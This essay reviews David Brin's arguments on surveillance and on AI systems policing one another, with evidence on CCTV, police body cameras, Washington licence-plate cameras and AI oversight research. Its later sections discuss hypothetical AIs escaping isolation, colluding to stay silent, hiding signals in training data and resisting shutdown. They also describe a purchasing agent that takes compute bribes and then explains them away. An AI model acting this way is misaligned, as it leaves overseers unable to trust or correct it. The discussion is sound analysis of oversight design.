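Later reviews found modest effects on average. Piza and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13%, a figure that SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) had already reported. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converted the same result differently and got 10%. By its conversion, crime fell by 39% in car parks and 18% in British schemes generally. Violent crime fell by only about 4%, which could be chance. Cameras watched live reduced crime, while those that only recorded had no clear effect. Gaffney and colleagues rated the 2019 review low in quality, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in the studies it pooled.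 But an earlier review of 44 studies, listed in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, had found a similar average of 16%.

Brin's case for accountability doesn't depend on these figures, since both of his cities have the same cameras and the same low crime. But the figures do matter to whether people should accept cameras at all, a choice he thinks they no longer have. Residents who expect street crime to vanish might accept cameras everywhere and argue only about who sees the pictures, while those who expect crime to fall by a tenth have more reason to ask whether they want the cameras.

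Brown also examined what the operators in King's Lynn were looking at. Their logs covered 4,091 incidents over 32 months, about half of which they had spotted themselves. The largest group of these involved "suspicious" people, mostly youths, who did not go on to commit offences. Operators also used the system to check on litter, unlicensed taxis and the tide. A public view of the control room, as in Brin's second city, would have let the town's teenagers prove that the operators were singling them out. Older residents might not have minded, because the cameras were popular. In a 1992 survey that Brown cites, only 6% of people were worried about them.

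### Cameras on the police

Body cameras look like a direct test of Brin's belief that officers behave better when someone may be watching. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, to work with cameras (1,189) or without them (1,035), then followed both groups for at least seven months.

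The cameras had no detectable effect on use of force or complaints from the public. Officers with cameras used force an estimated 74 more times per 1,000 officers a year than those without, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could easily be zero or a reduction. One possible reason is that residents' phones and street cameras already filmed officers in both groups. The team checked this by looking at night shifts, when fewer other cameras would be recording, and still found no effect on force.

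Results elsewhere vary. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and found about 17% fewer complaints against officers with cameras. It is unclear whether those officers behaved better or people complained less. Cameras reduced the use of force by 7% on average, but the margin of error ran from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase. Tentative evidence suggests that cameras reduce force more when officers have little choice about switching them on.

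These studies count against the idea that a camera improves the behavior of whoever is near it, but they don't test the second city. Police departments usually set the rules for recording and keep the footage. The camera also faces away from the officer and shows the encounter from the officer's side, and many officers like it because it protects them against false complaints. Brin once argued that fifty cameras at the Kennedy assassination would have settled the doubts about it. Dale Carrico's *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), a critique of the book, replies that this would depend on whose cameras they were.

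Schneier describes a case that shows why ownership matters. Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York in 2005, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. The police could not have lost this recording or left the device switched off, because Crespo had it.

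Brin wrote in 2008 that judges dismissed the arrests of people who had recorded the police "every time", although he gave no count. Officials now have other ways to resist being watched. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department said it put agents at risk and asked Apple to remove it. Because Apple controlled the app store, it could do this without a judge ruling on whether citizens could share what they had seen.

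### Washington State tries the second city

The closest thing to a test of Brin's second city happened by accident in Washington State. Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that photograph the licence plates of passing cars and store the images in a searchable database. In April 2025, Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist worried about privacy, asked the city of Stanwood for everything its Flock cameras had recorded during one hour in March. Stanwood and another small city, Sedro-Woolley, went to court to avoid releasing such images, according to The Daily Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act*.

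The cities lost that November. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the court reasoned that the images were public records because the cities had paid for them and used them for a government purpose. In a later case, a Snohomish County judge asked why a city could invade everybody's privacy and then deny everyone else access, according to The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record*. A Pierce County judge disagreed, ruling that images the police had not kept were exempt.

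Several police forces turned their cameras off rather than share them. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley did so before the first ruling, and Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County after it, according to GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras amid ruling*. The Skamania sheriff's office complained, in a statement quoted by the Camas-Washougal Post-Record, that the public would get far wider access than its own staff had.

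The objection wasn't only self-serving. In InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers*, Spokane County's sheriff, John Nowels, imagines a violent man who knows his former girlfriend's car and asks the county for every time a camera recorded it in the past month. Brin raised this problem in 1998 when he asked whether felons should have access, but he didn't answer the question. Barring felons wouldn't solve the problem, because many violent partners have no conviction.

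The state then passed a Driver Privacy Act that exempts the images from public disclosure. A judge ruled that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley still had to fulfil a request made before the law, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. But for new requests, the law moves the state towards Brin's first city, where only the police can see the pictures.

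Redmond's council went further and cancelled its Flock contract in July 2026, and the company had removed all 24 cameras by November, as Wixey (2026) reports in *City of Redmond removes all Flock cameras*. Brin had challenged Schneier to name one time in history when elites let themselves be blinded. Redmond is a small example, in which the police lost access to the cameras.

But the cameras are still spreading elsewhere in the state. *Washington law enforcement expands Flock camera use amid concerns* (Guzman, 2026) reported that more agencies were turning to them because they were short of officers. Dotson's *Renton City Council* (2026) reported that Renton kept its Flock system off but turned the plate readers in its police cars back on. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps the cameras, counted about 2,000 in the state, according to KIRO 7's *Which Washington cities use Flock and which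 do not* (2026). Brin also expects future cameras to be smaller than mosquitoes, and a council can't cancel a contract for a device it doesn't know about. His claim that laws can't remove cameras is therefore too strong for visible cameras that a city rents, but more plausible for hidden ones.

The Washington cases also suggest separating the public's view of the watchers from its view of everybody, which Brin's second city combines. A police department could publish a log of who searched the database, when and why, without publishing where each car had been. Citizens could then catch an officer tracking a former girlfriend without the log revealing her location to a violent civilian.

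## AI systems that hold one another accountable

A log of police searches helps citizens only if somebody can read it and recognize an abuse. Brin doubts that people will be able to inspect advanced AI this way, because it will work too fast and handle too much information. He wants other AI systems to inspect it instead.

By 2009, Brin had outlined how AI systems might hold one another accountable, in an exchange with the futurist George Dvorsky. In *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he pictured ordinary humans watching many powerful machine minds argue politely and catch one another's errors. He thought this would feel familiar, because most citizens can't follow a dispute about finance or science but are reassured to see rival experts challenge each other. He also favoured rights for AIs, because machines that feel they have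 a stake in a civilization may join in its mutual criticism.

Brin went further in a 2023 essay for Wired, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) summarizes his argument that people might hold powerful AI systems responsible if each is an individual that can say "I am me". He calls this individuation, and it is central to his book *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), Brin complained that ChatGPT's review had missed the main question, which was how to get very clever machines to keep one another honest even after companies and governments lose control of them.

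### Why Brin rejects a pause and built-in laws

In spring 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed a petition for a pause in AI research. That April, Brin told the engineering company Jacobs that he knew of only one such moratorium that had worked, the biologists' pause on genetic engineering associated with Asilomar. Laboratories stopped for about six months and worked out levels of containment. The field was small, nearly everyone in it agreed, governments backed them, and practical safety measures had already been proposed. Brin sees none of those conditions in AI. In an excerpt from the book, published in Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he adds that a forced pause would drive talent into secret laboratories, much as McCarthyism drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from America to China.

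This is a reasonable case against expecting everyone to stop. But Brin's own plan also needs a lot of agreement, since somebody has to set up a register of AI systems and persuade people to use it. His best defence is that a register can work with partial support, because an unregistered AI loses customers if enough of them insist on registration. Under a pause, a laboratory that ignores the rule gets ahead of those that obey.

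Brin also distrusts built-in laws, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that robots must not harm people and must obey them. He wrote *Foundation's Triumph*, a novel that resolves unfinished storylines in Asimov's universe, and concluded that very intelligent beings under such laws become lawyers. A rule against harming humans leaves open what counts as harm, so a system that would gain from a harmful action can look for an interpretation that allows it. In *Contemplating life* (2024) and other posts, he adds that companies have little incentive to pay to build in such rules, and that preaching never did much to restrain human predators.

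The comparison with preaching is too pessimistic, because developers can change how a model behaves by training it on written principles and examples of good conduct, which no priest could do to a king. But a small amount of later training can undo some of that work, so Brin has a point that good instruction shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### Castles, blobs and Skynet

Brin thinks experts keep imagining AI in three ways, all of them bad. In the first, which he compares to feudalism, companies and governments own the powerful systems and rule through them. In the second, which he compares to chaos, systems copy themselves without limit and spread everywhere, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, which he compares to absolute monarchy, they merge into a single ruler, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

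In 2024 Brin accused Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, of combining such clichés in one interview. Schmidt expected millions of AI agents to work together, trusted well-run Western companies to behave, and wanted limits on the spread of powerful systems. Brin found these views contradictory, but they need not be, because companies could control their systems at first and lose control of copies later.

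Brin isn't satisfied with tighter control either. In a May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) discussed a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a server cut off from the internet and disappears when the server is unplugged. He warned that isolation creates incentives for escape, and that any system that got out would be the ancestor of those that followed. That would require a system able to escape, survive and copy itself, but if such systems exist, isolation has to work every time.

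His alternative is modelled on the way people identify themselves to a bank. On the Mindplex podcast in 2024, he proposed that every AI above a certain level should register and keep an ID in a known piece of computer hardware. The rest of the system could run anywhere. Customers would check the ID and the reputation attached to it before doing business with the system. Systems that refused to identify themselves would get less business and therefore fewer resources. By March 2026 he wanted a unique digital licence for every agent, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

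Registered systems would earn memory and processing power by exposing rivals' faults. Those that grew more capable and behaved well could also reproduce, splitting into smaller systems so that none became too big to compete fairly. Brin admits this last part "could be tricky".

Brin insists that having one chatbot check another is not enough, because a program without a sense of self has no motive to champion anyone. When a reader described agents that bid for tasks and build up reputations, Brin replied in the comments on *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026) that incentives for accountability work only on individuals. His claim seems wrong for ordinary inspection. A smoke detector works without a motive, and a company can train a model to find faults without giving it a self. The claim is stronger for the situation Brin fears most, in which nobody can order the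 inspector to work any more and it needs its own reason to continue.

### A lawyer against a lawyer

Brin told Jacobs that if a clever, predatory lawyer attacks you, you hire one of your own. He thinks people should do the same with AI. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent keeps ordering from one expensive supplier. The hospital hires a rival agent, which searches the records and reports that the supplier has been giving the purchasing agent free computing time. The purchasing agent answers that this was an ordinary volume discount.

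In court, a judge with no stake in the matter would decide. *AIlien Minds* proposes disputation arenas for AI, formal contests modelled on trials, scientific review and markets. The hospital's staff could probably judge this case themselves, because the rival has already picked out the suspicious payment and they need only read the contract. They would have more trouble with an accusation that the agent was planning something, since there might be no document to read. If they asked a third AI to decide, they would need a reason to trust that one too.

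It is less clear who would fund the rewards. Brin suggested to Jacobs that an AI might earn a quadrillion computing cycles on a supercomputer for uncovering a plot, but he didn't say who would supply them. The hospital would pay to catch its own crooked agent, but it has little reason to pay to protect the agent's other customers. Governments or fines could cover the rest, but accusers paid from fines have an incentive to bring false charges. Requiring a deposit that they lose if the charge fails would discourage false charges, but also true ones that are hard to prove.

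The guilty agent would lose its reputation, business and computing time. This deters only a system that can own something and expects to keep it by behaving well. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, that AI systems currently have nothing to lose. They consider a human-level AI whose goals differ from those of the company that owns it. The company will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI can expect this, so the threat of further punishment does little to deter it.

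Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cancer cure. After enough trades, both sides would have more to gain from continuing than from fighting, and courts could punish an AI by taking away what it had earned.

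Brin, Salib and Goldstein all want AI rights for practical reasons, but Brin relies on rivalry among AIs to restrain them, while Salib and Goldstein rely on trade between AIs and people. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would supply the penalty that Brin's scheme needs. Their argument is weakest if AIs become better than people at everything. They reply that trade could still benefit both sides, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on tasks people can do. The AI would then gain something from trade, but it might gain more by seizing the land and electricity that people use.

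### Which copy is guilty?

A court can punish a thief because the person who stole the money is the same person who goes to prison. Software doesn't persist as a single individual in this way. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and none of the other systems admits to authorizing the change.

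Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI agent with stable, coherent goals so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong. They cite a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems*, as an example of an approach that could establish thin identity but not thick. Brin's register has the same limitation. A developer could retrain a system that has a spotless record, or a system could lend its ID to another, and customers would still see the old reputation.

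A reader of Brin's blog made a similar objection, that humans run on their own hardware and AIs generally don't. Brin's physical ID partly answers this, since he wants to be able to say of a rogue system, "I know where her chip is". But destroying the chip would only cut the system off from honest customers, and copies could keep running elsewhere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was also on the Mindplex podcast, preferred a cryptographic ID because an army could seize a physical one. He added that countries might refuse to recognize each other's IDs.

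Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and the law would recognize an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI in charge would have good reason to choose carefully which other AIs could use the certificate, because one with different goals could waste the company's resources or get it sued. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those whose AIs shared the same goals.

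This is a clever way to punish a group without deciding how many minds are in it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign, partly to create an "individual" it can sanction. But bankruptcy comes after the damage, and an AI that expects to gain more from one large theft than from years of business may not care whether its company survives.

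Developers may also be able to train AI systems to have a sense of individuality. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with a different unit, such as its whole model family instead of a single conversation, can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. This is encouraging for Brin, though an identity created with a few instructions may be just as easy to change.

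Separate systems might also choose to merge. Goertzel noted that ten thousand AIs, unlike ten thousand people, could fuse into one mind, which might be more efficient. Brin replied that nobody would be left to criticize the merged mind's delusions, and that neither nature nor history favours monoliths. Goertzel wasn't convinced that engineered minds must be prone to delusion as humans are. But he agreed that mutual accountability would matter greatly in the first years after AI reached human level, when different groups of people would still have AIs on their side.

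### When rivals are unequal or keep quiet

A good lawyer is little help against an opponent who is a thousand times better. Schneier's objection to transparency, that information is worth more to those who already have power, applies here too. Brin reminded Goertzel that young male Cape buffalo band together to hunt lions, so weaker AIs might likewise band together against a stronger one. Spotting a fraud may also take less ability than planning it. The rewards are a bigger problem, because if the best accuser wins more computing power, it becomes better at winning the next case. Brin would have large winners split up, but that requires someone strong enough to force them.

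Two systems that know each other's faults may also gain more from staying silent than from the reward for informing. In principle, having many rivals helps, because a single informer can break up a conspiracy. If twenty systems each had a 90% chance of staying silent and decided independently, the chance that all twenty stayed silent would be only about 12%. If all twenty were copies that decided alike, it would be 90%, so adding more copies of the same model gives little protection.

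Brin told Mindplex that refusing to deal with unregistered AIs would put schemers at a disadvantage even if they cooperated in secret. But registered systems can cooperate in secret too. The web page for *AiLIEN MINDS* says that AIs whose makers try to teach them ethics "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they can act for themselves. Brin uses this as an argument against teaching AIs ethics, but collusion is at least as serious a problem for a scheme that relies on AIs informing on one another. His May update also mentions models that passed traits to other models through hidden signals in training data. This shows that models can influence one another in ways people may not notice, though it isn't a conspiracy.

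### Do AI critics make different mistakes?

Brin's case for criticism depends on people having different delusions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether this is true of language models. Raw agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. The measure they started from subtracts this expected agreement:

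*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means they always fail together. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

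"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In its tests, nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

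These were older models answering exam questions, a very different task from reporting a rival's misconduct. Still, the results count against having AIs check one another, because the most capable critics may share the culprit's blind spots. They also support Brin's preference for variety. In another experiment, a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike. Competition between companies won't produce that variety by itself if their best models keep becoming more similar.

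### Who can tell which accuser is right?

Brin has already tried a small version of his scheme. A reader gave Claude the text of *AIlien Minds* and ChatGPT's review of it, and Claude wrote a critique listing five failures, including that the review never mentioned individuation. Brin judged the critique accurate. He admits the contest was unfair, because Claude had also seen Brin's notes on the review. He could also judge the critique easily because he wrote the book, but most people choosing between two AI accusers will know much less about the subject than the AIs do.

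Asking another model to choose may not help. Goel and colleagues could detect their judges' favouritism because the exam questions had known answers. When one AI accuses a rival of plotting something, there is no known answer to check the verdict against, so a judge could side with whichever party resembled it unnoticed. A disputation arena would still need human experts for such cases, who might also struggle to decide them.

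AI systems acting as critics are much more useful when people can test their accusations, as they often can in computer security. In his May update, Brin says Anthropic's model Mythos was finding security flaws in other systems extremely quickly, which set off a worldwide scramble to repair or exploit hidden weaknesses. An expert can check a report of such a flaw by trying the attack on a test machine, without trusting the model.

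The same update quotes a warning that only an equally advanced AI defence can match an attacker who uses AI. If the warning is right, it supports Brin's idea of setting AI against AI, but not his claim that the defending AI must be an individual with something to gain. A company that wants to protect its own software has a reason to look for flaws, and the model it uses needs no reputation or reward.
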